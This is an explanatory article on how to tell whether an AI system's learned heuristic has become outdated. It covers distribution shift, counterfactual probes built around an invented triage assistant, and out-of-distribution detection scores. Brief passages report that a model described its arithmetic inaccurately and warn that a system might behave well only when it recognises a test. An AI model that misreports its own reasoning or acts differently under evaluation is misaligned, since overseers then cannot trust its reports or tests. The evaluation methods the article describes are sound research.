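# How to tell whether an AI system's learned heuristic has become outdated

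## What it means for a learned heuristic to be outdated

A learned heuristic is a rule of thumb that an AI system acquires in training, linking a feature of the input (the cue) to an action. Systems that learn from examples pick up such rules easily because a rule that gives the right answer often enough will survive training, whether or not it reflects anything lasting about the world. The heuristic is outdated if it was adequate under the training conditions but no longer is because those conditions have changed. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a shop's recommendation system that works well through the winter but keeps recommending Santa hats long after Christmas.

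The cue can be something that no person would think of using. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) planted cues in the training data that agreed with the right answer, so a language model could score well by reading the cue instead of doing the computation. One cue was whether the final answer stood at an even or an odd position in the model's written working. When the cue no longer predicted the right answer, the model's answers still frequently matched the cue.

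Biologists call this pattern in animals an evolutionary trap. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* applies the term to lake sturgeon, which time their spawning by temperature and the moon, cues that a warming climate can make unreliable. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes how some aquatic insects are drawn to polarised light, which used to lead them to water. The insects still respond to the light the same way, but roads and buildings now reflect it more strongly than streams do, so they lay their eggs on those surfaces, where the eggs die.

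### Three faults that look alike

Wrong answers alone do not show that a heuristic is outdated. The heuristic may never have worked, or the system may be misapplying one that still works.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* also describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars whose learned rule never worked on real roads. The company trained it partly on images from a game engine that gave every stretch of roadside the same simple texture, and the detector learned that texture. It did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. It failed because the images had never been a fair sample of real roads, not because the roads had changed. A good score on data from the training source therefore does not establish that a rule ever worked in the world. Before calling a rule outdated, an examiner needs some evidence of how it did in real use before the change.

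The standard example of a rule that worked and then stopped working is a model from the software company Epic Systems, which the University of Michigan Hospital used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital had to switch the model off because it was raising false alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Some of the model's errors may have had nothing to do with the pandemic, however. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites an evaluation that found the model "substantially worse" in use than the vendor claimed.

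Applying a heuristic badly is also different from using an outdated one. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarises the psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips and lapses, in which a person carries out a sound plan badly, and mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong or does not suit the situation. A system that flawlessly applies an outdated heuristic makes a mistake in Reason's sense. A system that drops a line of the record, or whose output varies at random from one run to the next, makes something closer to a slip. Such slips tend to be scattered across all kinds of cases, whereas an outdated heuristic fails repeatedly on the cases where its cue has become misleading.

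### Two ways the data can change

A little notation makes "the conditions have changed" precise. Let x stand for the input and y for the right answer. The data have a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and answer, and this splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The factor p(x) gives how often each input turns up. The factor p(y | x) gives, for a particular input, how likely each answer is to be the right one. A distribution shift is any difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. If q stands for the distribution in use, there are two pure cases, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes in this same notation:

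- Input shift: p(x) p(y | x) becomes q(x) p(y | x). Different inputs arrive, and the right answer for each input stays the same.
- Relation shift: p(x) p(y | x) becomes p(x) q(y | x). The same inputs arrive, and the right answer for some of them is now different.

The technical literature mostly calls these covariate shift and concept shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), for example, still distinguishes between them.

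A program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs faces an input shift when it is given cartoons. The images look different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. A translation program faces a relation shift when it is used in different parts of the United States, because the same fizzy drink has different names and a translation that is right in one region is wrong in another. Relation shifts also occur between software interfaces. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that some interfaces to the task-planning service Todoist treat priority 1 as the highest, while others treat 4 as the highest. A program that uses one interface's numbering in the other marks the most urgent task as the least urgent.

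Either shift can make a heuristic outdated. A relation shift changes the correct answer for some cases, so the rule can start getting them wrong. An input shift leaves the correct answers unchanged, but it can make common the once-rare cases that the rule always got wrong.

A pure relation shift changes the correct answers but not the inputs, so it cannot be detected from the inputs alone. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those in the training data, therefore misses such shifts. Detecting them requires labels, meaning correct answers from some source outside the system.

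Whether a change counts as a relation shift or an input shift can depend on what x contains. Suppose a shop's recommendation system receives a customer's purchase history but no date. The best recommendation for the same history is a Santa hat in December and something else in January, which is a relation shift. If the input also includes the date, January is a kind of input that is new to the system, which is an input shift. Cai and colleagues list unrecorded factors among the causes of relation shift, along with changes in measurement and in how users behave. An examiner should therefore say what x contains before saying which shift has occurred.

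The sepsis model shows how easily a change in the patients can be confused with a change in what a fever means. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a model that was working properly would have flagged a larger share of them. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so we cannot tell from the counts whether the meaning of a fever had also changed.

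Different causes of a drop in accuracy also call for different remedies. Cai and colleagues train a model to predict whether a person has a job using data from West Virginia, where it is right 70% of the time, and apply it in Maryland, where it is right 61% of the time. If Maryland just has more of the kinds of people whose employment the model already predicted poorly, it may be enough to give them more weight in the old data and retrain. But if people with the same characteristics have a different chance of being employed in Maryland, the relationship the model learned no longer holds, and someone may have to collect new employment data there. Comparing the old relationship with the new one only works for kinds of people who are common in both states.

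### What an outside examiner can see

The examiner works from outside the system, with what Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) call black-box access in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. The examiner has inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour, but needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn anything deeper. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties who assess the most advanced systems often can only send queries and read the responses.

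The examiner can choose the inputs and, if the system acts as well as answers, record its actions, including whether it looked anything up before acting. The examiner can also run the same input many times, which is necessary because many systems pick their outputs partly at random and a single answer may be a fluke. However, providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, and then, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn, the later runs no longer test the same system. An identical copy helps a lot, if the examiner can get one. The examiner can then give a piece of information to one copy and not the other. If the two behave differently over many runs, the information is the likely cause.

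A system's behaviour does not reveal the reasons behind it. Many systems will give reasons when asked, but those explanations are also outputs and can be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers examined the internal workings of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but it described its method as ordinary column addition, carrying the one. An examiner who had only that description could not have detected the discrepancy.

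### An invented example: the triage assistant

In an invented example, a hospital's triage assistant reads a short intake record for each person who arrives at the emergency department and marks the patient "urgent" or "can wait". It learned the heuristic "ambulance means urgent" in training, so it marks everyone who comes by ambulance "urgent" and everyone who walks in "can wait". The examiner does not know about the heuristic yet.

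Of 10,000 arrivals during the period the training data covers, 20% come by ambulance. Urgent cases make up 80% of the ambulance patients and 10% of the walk-ins.

| Invented figures | Patients | Urgent | Not urgent | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Walk-in | 8,000 | 800 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,400 | 7,600 | 8,800 |

The rule is right in 8,800 of 10,000 cases, or 88%. As a sum of proportions:

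0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.16 + 0.72 = 0.88

If x is how the patient arrived and y is whether the case is urgent, the 20% belongs to p(x), and the 80% and 10% belong to p(y | x). An input shift would change the 20%, while a relation shift would change the 80%, the 10%, or both.

The 88% figure makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. An assistant that told everybody to wait would be right 76% of the time, and this one still misses 800 of the 2,400 urgent patients, a third of them. The hospital must decide what performance is adequate, because a rule can be called outdated only relative to some standard. Suppose the invented hospital accepted 88% for a first sorting, with nurses checking the results. Any later decline would then be measured against that baseline.

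### Ignorance and adherence

Suppose that in the invented hospital an ambulance stops being a good sign of urgency, but the assistant still treats it as one. The explanation could be ignorance or adherence. Ignorance means that the system lacks the information that things have changed, or has not looked for it. Adherence means that it keeps to the old rule even though the examiner can show that it has taken in that information. Neither term implies intention. A system can adhere simply because training made the old response so strong that a sentence reporting the change does not override it.

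AI agents often seem not to notice that their environment has changed. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), which tests agents in environments that change partway through, agents gave identical assessments of the environment before and after the change in 36.3% of eligible episodes.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models command-line tasks, then altered the computer so that a strategy that had worked no longer did, for instance by making a folder read-only. Average success on one set of tasks fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the researchers stated the exact change in the instructions, without advice on how to handle it, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, with a range from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the loss therefore came from not being told the exact change in advance. The rest may partly reflect adherence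 to the old strategy, but a model that knows the folder is read-only may also be unable to find another way to do the task.

It is easy to think a system has the information when it does not. Xu and colleagues tested agents that had used a piece of software successfully before it changed without warning. The agents' old habit was stored in the conversation or in memory files rather than learned in training, but the difficulty is the same. In a test that also put a version number in every tool description, a notice that the service had been updated, with a pointer to the documentation, raised success only from 46% to 50%. This small gain is not enough to show adherence, because the notice did not state what had changed, and an agent that never opened the documentation still did not know. In one run, the agent remarked that the current specification no longer listed a certain field but used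 the field anyway because the software had accepted it before, which is adherence if the remark can be trusted.

The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. Ignorance calls for information, such as a notice, a new field in the record or a prompt to check, while adherence calls for a change to the system itself, such as retraining or replacement. Giving an adherent system more information may do nothing, or even do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect keys in a game where keys were scarce and each one opened a box with a reward. In a version with more keys than boxes, the agent went on competently collecting keys, though most were useless. The paper argues that when a system plans towards the wrong target, a better model of its surroundings can make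 things worse, because the system then pursues that target more effectively.

The examiner has to answer several questions in order, starting with which rule the system follows, whether the inputs have changed, and whether the rule still gives right answers. The next questions are whether the system can do what the new conditions require, and whether it notices the change or looks for one. The last is whether its behaviour changes once somebody tells it about the change or shows it. Only then can the examiner decide between ignorance and adherence, record the finding and choose the right remedy.

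## Finding out which rule the system follows

In the invented hospital, an assistant that follows the rule "ambulance means urgent" is right in 88% of cases. A second assistant might ignore how patients arrive and go by pulse, breathing and complaint. Suppose it is also right in 88% of cases, because intake notes are short and leave things out. Nobody could tell the two assistants apart by their scores on test cases from the training period. Their scores would differ only once ambulances began bringing in many people with minor complaints.

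D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its usual name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different systems that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people, I, grows roughly as

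dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts fix only the difference β − 1/D. Growth of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 5, and it fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 just as well. In the paper's simulation, two such pairs matched the early data identically and then predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict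 its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Sometimes a system scores higher by following the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, so a classifier that ignored them would have done worse on the test. The rule "ambulance means urgent" may also have improved the score, because an ambulance was good evidence of urgency during the training period.

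### The procedure

The examiner first lists candidate cues, meaning anything in the input that tended to go along with the output in the past. For the triage assistant, these might be the mode of arrival, the patient's age, the hour, the length of the note and the clinical signs themselves. Asking the system for its reasons can add cues to the list, but the examiner should not remove a cue because the system leaves it out. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes models that used a planted cue without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

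Next the examiner works out what each candidate rule predicts and looks for cases where the predictions differ. Cases where all the rules agree can't help tell them apart, however many there are. It is best to write the predictions down before running the tests, since almost any set of outputs will fit some rule thought up afterwards.

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open models puzzles with several correct solutions and tried to predict which solution each model would favour. One candidate rule was to fill in the items in order of name, and another was to start with the item that had the fewest options left. Hou and Tang fixed their predictions in advance. Where the two rules disagreed, "fewest options first" matched more of the answers in every model, by 26 to 45 percentage points.

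However, the item with the fewest options was usually also the one the clues mentioned most often. Hou and Tang therefore repeated some clues to add mentions without removing options, and the four models they tested this way still followed the options. When they then wrote a clue that gave one item both the fewest options and the fewest mentions, only two of the four clearly followed the options. They therefore describe the rule only loosely, and as a description of the models' outputs, not of the computation inside them. Someone examining the triage assistant could easily have the same trouble separating two rules. If paramedics add their own readings, ambulance notes are longer, and "long note means urgent" would fit the archive nearly as well as "ambulance means urgent".

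An examiner can separate entangled cues by changing one fact at a time. Two inputs that differ in a single fact are a minimal pair, and researchers call the edited one a counterfactual. When both inputs describe the same patient, differences between patients cannot explain a difference in the output. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested whether details such as race, sex or barriers to care changed the advice, using 60 patient descriptions that each served as their own control. If the examiner varies two facts in every combination, the results also show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

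Each version then has to go through the system many times, unless the examiner can switch off the randomness. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* sampled each item ten times with the cue and ten times without. The cue counted as having an effect on an item only if

p(a = X | cue) − p(a = X | no cue) > 0.2

where a is the model's answer and X is the answer the cue points to.

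Finally, the examiner runs archived cases from before the suspected change through the current system. If the outputs match those the hospital logged at the time, the rule was probably in place all along. If they differ, somebody may have altered the system since, and the rule could be new rather than outdated. The archive also includes records of real patients whose clinical signs disagreed with the cue, which the examiner can use to check the artificial cases.

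### Two founding experiments

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known test of this kind for language. It covers natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were taking shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In MNLI, the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported that shortcut and 261 contradicted it, so it was right about 89% of the time when it applied.

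HANS covers three such shortcuts. For each one, the researchers wrote five sentence templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", though both sentences use the same words. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that are plausible in either order, so that a model could not succeed just by spotting absurd sentences.

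BERT, then one of the strongest language models, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, where guessing would have given 50%, it scored 95% to 99% when the shortcuts were right and 4% to 16% when they were wrong. This contrast is convincing because a model that merely found the sentences confusing should have done badly in both cases. People recruited online averaged 76% on a sample of the sentences, and they did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" (75%) or "no" (77%). The sentences were somewhat hard, but that does not explain why BERT failed mainly where the shortcuts were wrong.

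Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same examples can differ in how much they follow the word-overlap rule. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on sentences that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors, ranged from 0% to 66.2%. An examiner therefore has to test the particular copy in use, and test it again after any retraining, even if the vendor reports the same accuracy.

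The equivalent experiment for images set two cues against each other in the same picture. Researchers disagreed over whether image-recognition networks rely mainly on an object's shape or its surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed the texture by showing silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but networks tend to do badly on any picture unlike their training photographs, so the result did not show which cue they relied on.

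They then made 1,280 pictures with natural-looking surfaces in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The pictures covered 16 categories and were built from source images that all four tested networks had classified correctly. The instructions to the human participants favoured neither cue. Among answers that matched one cue or the other, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time. The other three networks also chose texture more often, between 57.1% and 82.8% of the time. These percentages leave out a substantial number of answers that matched neither cue, so they do not measure overall accuracy.

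Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on images whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings. Its share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81%. The network had been able to use shape all along, but training on the original photographs had done little to make it do so.

### Probes of current models

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive there to wash my car? Most chat assistants recommended walking. The short distance is the cue for that answer, but the car has to be at the car wash, so the right answer is to drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that answering "drive" is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that always recommends driving would also get it right. A tester can distinguish the two by changing the errand, since someone who only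 wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs, had people validate them, and ran each version seven times on ten models. Let p_A be how often a model picks the more demanding option (driving, in this example) when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R how often it picks that option when a small edit has removed the requirement. They define selectivity as

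S = p_A − p_R

so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0, whichever answer it is. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00, the best of the ten, but a p_R of 0.18, which gave it a selectivity of 0.82 and put it fourth. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 and 0.31, for a selectivity of 0.61. The human raters reached 0.87, although that figure is flattering because their ratings also decided which pairs to keep. All ten models looked better on the one-sided test than on the pairs.

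The researchers read the exact probability of each answer from seven open-weight models as they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only shifted the curve. If the models had decided by the need to bring the car, distance would have made no difference. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance but still had a curve of that shape. So a model can give a run of correct answers while still following a misleading cue, if the cue is too weak to change them. An outside examiner usually cannot see these probabilities, but can approximate them by repeating the question many times at each of several distances.

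The closest real counterpart to the triage example is a study of ten open models that assign children in an emergency department to one of five levels of urgency. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added a single phrase of context to each record, such as the child's insurance, language, housing, or arrival by private vehicle or ambulance, and left the clinical facts unchanged. They instructed the models to judge on clinical condition. Across all the phrases, the basic version of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its urgency level in 16.02% of comparisons, compared with 5.27% after further training on triage cases. Larger models and medical models did not consistently change their answers less often, so an examiner cannot infer the rule from the type of model.

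Aljohani and colleagues note that not every such shift is a fault, because some context bears on how ill a patient is. A probe can show that the output depends on a cue, but whether it should is a medical question.

An examiner can test a system that acts by changing its surroundings and recording what it does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a grid to a goal. When they left a key in the grid but removed the door it opened, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another layout, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present, compared with 75.5% in a matched control grid without the key.

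### The triage assistant under test

At the invented hospital, the examiner takes 100 intake notes and writes each in four versions, with the patient arriving by ambulance or walking in, and with serious or minor clinical signs. Everything else stays the same, including the length. The examiner runs each version through the assistant ten times and counts it as flagged if most runs mark it "urgent".

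| Invented figures: notes flagged "urgent", out of 100 | Serious signs | Minor signs | Difference made by the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 97 | 90 | 7 |
| Walk-in | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| Difference made by arrival | 62 | 85 | |

The average effect of each factor is the mean of its two differences:

Arrival: (62 + 85) / 2 = 73.5 points

Clinical signs: (7 + 30) / 2 = 18.5 points

An assistant that went only by clinical signs would have flagged all 100 notes in each cell of the "serious" column and none in the "minor" column. This one relies mainly on how the patient arrives. It flagged 90 of 100 patients with minor signs who came by ambulance, and told 65 of 100 patients with serious signs who walked in to wait.

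The averages don't show that clinical signs make a difference of 30 points among walk-ins but only 7 among ambulance patients. So the assistant does use clinical signs, but mostly for walk-ins. "Ambulance means urgent" is therefore a simplification, because that rule alone would have produced 100 for both ambulance groups and 0 for both walk-in groups.

The simplification costs very little on the old data. If serious and minor signs correspond to urgent and non-urgent cases, the rates in the table can be applied to the 10,000 arrivals of the training period:

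1,600 × 0.97 + 400 × 0.10 + 800 × 0.35 + 7,200 × 0.95 = 1,552 + 40 + 280 + 6,840 = 8,712

That is 87%, compared with 88% for the pure rule. The pure rule still roughly describes what the assistant does, and it would have been very hard to tell the two apart by their accuracy.

### How probes mislead

An edited input may be so unusual that the system's response to it means little. Silhouettes had this problem in the texture experiment, and so could a triage note that described a patient in cardiac arrest who walked up to the desk. One check is to have people rate how natural the inputs seem without telling them which ones are edited. Li and colleagues did this, and even their unedited texts averaged just under 4 out of 5, so it helps to have the originals rated too. A better check, where records exist, is to look for real cases with the same combination of facts. The invented hospital's training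 period had 800 urgent walk-ins and 400 non-urgent ambulance patients, so neither combination is strange in itself.

A more common fault is that the edit changes more than the examiner intended. "Walked in" describes how a patient arrived, but it also implies that the patient can walk, which is a clinical sign. "Came in a relative's car" would be a cleaner contrast with "came by ambulance". Li and colleagues had two people compare each pair side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed, which catches many of these slips.

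It does not catch a subtler one, which is that some models change their answers after almost any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Simply paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is not evidence of a sizeable gender effect. They then re-examined an earlier triage study, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the words. Of 120 statistical tests, only 5 still showed an effect, and none of those involved gender.

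Including harmless paraphrases in every probe shows how much the output changes because of wording alone. Repeated runs are no substitute, because they measure only random variation. In the re-examined study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than random variation between runs would produce, but in 12 of those 14 the change was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. In the invented example, suppose that harmless rewording changes the output for 6 notes in 100. The 85-point effect of mode of arrival on minor cases would be far too large for wording to explain, but the 7-point effect of clinical signs among ambulance patients might be little more than sensitivity to wording.

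Yang and colleagues also tested the method itself. They swapped the patient's gender and asked two models whether the patient was male. This edit had to matter, and it changed the answer in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other. Changing the patient's age by one year, which should not matter for that question, had almost no effect. An examiner who includes one edit of each kind will notice if a probe detects nothing or everything. A null result still needs careful interpretation because a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of a clinical note, which makes the comparison too strict.

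If an item was in the training text, the system may be repeating a known answer. This could happen with the car-wash question, which was all over the internet. BERT's score on HANS rose to 100% in every category after it trained on 30,000 extra examples built from the HANS templates, though none of the examples was a test sentence. On templates left out of the extra training, its results were mixed, and it scored 0% on one kind of passive sentence. New sentences in a familiar pattern are therefore not enough. The examiner should write items in new patterns, keep them private, and compare the results with those on any published test. Old records may also be in the training data, so the safest archived cases date from after that data ends but before the suspected change.

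The system might also detect that it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals could behave well in an evaluation if that served those goals. Even a system without such goals could behave differently if the test notes are tidier than real ones. The examiner can reduce the risk by copying the format and typing errors of real notes and by mixing the probes into the ordinary flow of cases, with safeguards to prevent invented patients from being assigned real beds.

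The log of ordinary work is another check, because it records what the system did when nobody was testing it. Suppose the invented hospital's log covers 10,000 arrivals from before the change, with the same mix of patients as the training period. If the probes are accurate, the assistant will have flagged about 280 of the 800 urgent walk-ins. If the log shows roughly that number, the probe result holds for ordinary work too. If it shows 600, something is wrong with the probes. The assistant may have recognised the test, or the notes may have been badly written, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

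## Checking whether the inputs have changed

Once the examiner knows that the triage assistant relies mainly on how patients arrive, the next step is to check whether the intake records still resemble those from training. This check needs no labels, so the examiner can run it on today's records without waiting for doctors to decide which patients were really urgent.

OOD detection works on one input at a time. A detector gives each input x a score s(x), which should be high for inputs like those in the training data. The examiner runs the detector on familiar records that played no part in building it, and picks a threshold γ that 95% of them reach. From then on:

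s(x) ≥ γ: treat x as familiar

s(x) < γ: flag x

Setting γ this way fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, so 10,000 arrivals will set off about 500 alarms even if nothing has changed. The examiner has to compare the number of alarms with that figure.

### Three ways to score an input

The standard scores come from inside a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. The classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and from these computes one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

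p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

s(x) = max_c p(c | x)

This is simply the classifier's confidence in its favourite answer. A low value means that it is torn between classes.

The energy score uses what *BootOOD* (2025) describes as the log-sum-exp of the logits:

s(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Energy is the negative of this score, so unfamiliar inputs should have high energy and low scores. The score is close to the largest logit, so it is high when the input strongly suggests at least one class. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level. Suppose the logits for "urgent" and "can wait" are 6 and 2 for one invented record, and 2 and −2 for another. The maximum softmax probability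 is 0.98 for both, but the energy scores are 6.02 and 2.02.

Mahalanobis distance works on the features, e(x). Let μ_c be the average features of the training examples in class c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Then:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The score is the negative of the squared distance from the input to the nearest class average, with each direction measured in units of its usual spread. With a single feature, a value 30 above the average has a squared distance of 9 if the standard deviation is 10, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 30. The minus sign gives distant inputs low scores.

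An outside examiner often has neither logits nor features. Probabilities alone can't be used for the energy score, because they add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every input would get the same score. The examiner can instead run the inputs through a separate model. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) screen prompts for language models this way in *Trust The Typical*. Three text-embedding models turn each prompt into numbers, and the detector compares these with the numbers for a collection of safe prompts, so it needs nothing from the model that will answer.

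### Measuring how well a detector works

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detector's hit rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

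A detector in use has one threshold, so researchers also report its error rate at a fixed setting. They call this rate FPR95, a label with two meanings. In most work on images, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, which is a miss rate. Ganguly and colleagues use it for the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, which is a false-alarm rate. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge how many alarms to expect.

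The scores can differ widely on the same data. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares them on ResNet-50, using ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data.

| AUROC in % | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.41 | 82.43 | 84.86 | 85.23 |
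| Energy score | 90.63 | 88.70 | 89.06 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.67 | 89.80 | 69.27 | 74.25 |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three on textures and by far the worst on the other two collections. The energy score has the best average, but it still missed 38% of the unfamiliar images when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. *CORE* (2026) also reports that no such score is reliably the best across networks and datasets. So an examiner who doesn't know what kind of change to expect can't tell which score to use.

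### What the scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more basic than the choice of score. A confidence score measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its known labels fits. A distance score measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training data. The examiner wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution, and such an input can still produce a confident answer and ordinary features.

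Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. To tell a cat from a truck, a network needs to detect something like fur or legs, and the task doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

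A classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones, so its confidence is an unreliable sign of whether the inputs have changed. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right and the classifier is unsure. Confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a test of 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar images, four confidence-based scores, including the energy score, each failed to flag more than 60% of the images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

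The invented triage assistant, for example, marks almost everybody who comes by ambulance "urgent", probably with high confidence. If a new kind of patient starts coming by ambulance, the assistant's confidence may well stay high, and a detector based on that confidence would then miss both the change in patients and the errors the heuristic makes on them.

Li and colleagues then measured how well a network's features could separate familiar from unfamiliar images at best. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on examples of both kinds and tested it on further images from the same collections. A real detector has no such examples to learn from. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult collection, the oracle still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. They treat this shortfall as an error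 that no feature-based score can remove, although the result only establishes a limit for linear scores.

Most of the features hindered detection. When the researchers kept only the main directions in which the features varied, choosing the number that worked best for each collection, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But choosing that number required having the unfamiliar images. The 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

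A later experiment suggests that the oracle sets an unfairly high standard. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) also fitted a linear detector on images known to be unfamiliar. On more images from the same collection, it reached an AUROC of 98.9% with ImageNet as the familiar data and 94.5% with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. On a collection not used in the fitting, the figures fell to 91.7% and 74.7%. A simple formula fitted without any unfamiliar images did better on CIFAR-100, at 80.8%. The detector had largely learned to recognise the one collection it was fitted on. Fully closing the gap between real detectors and the oracle would therefore require knowing in advance what would change.

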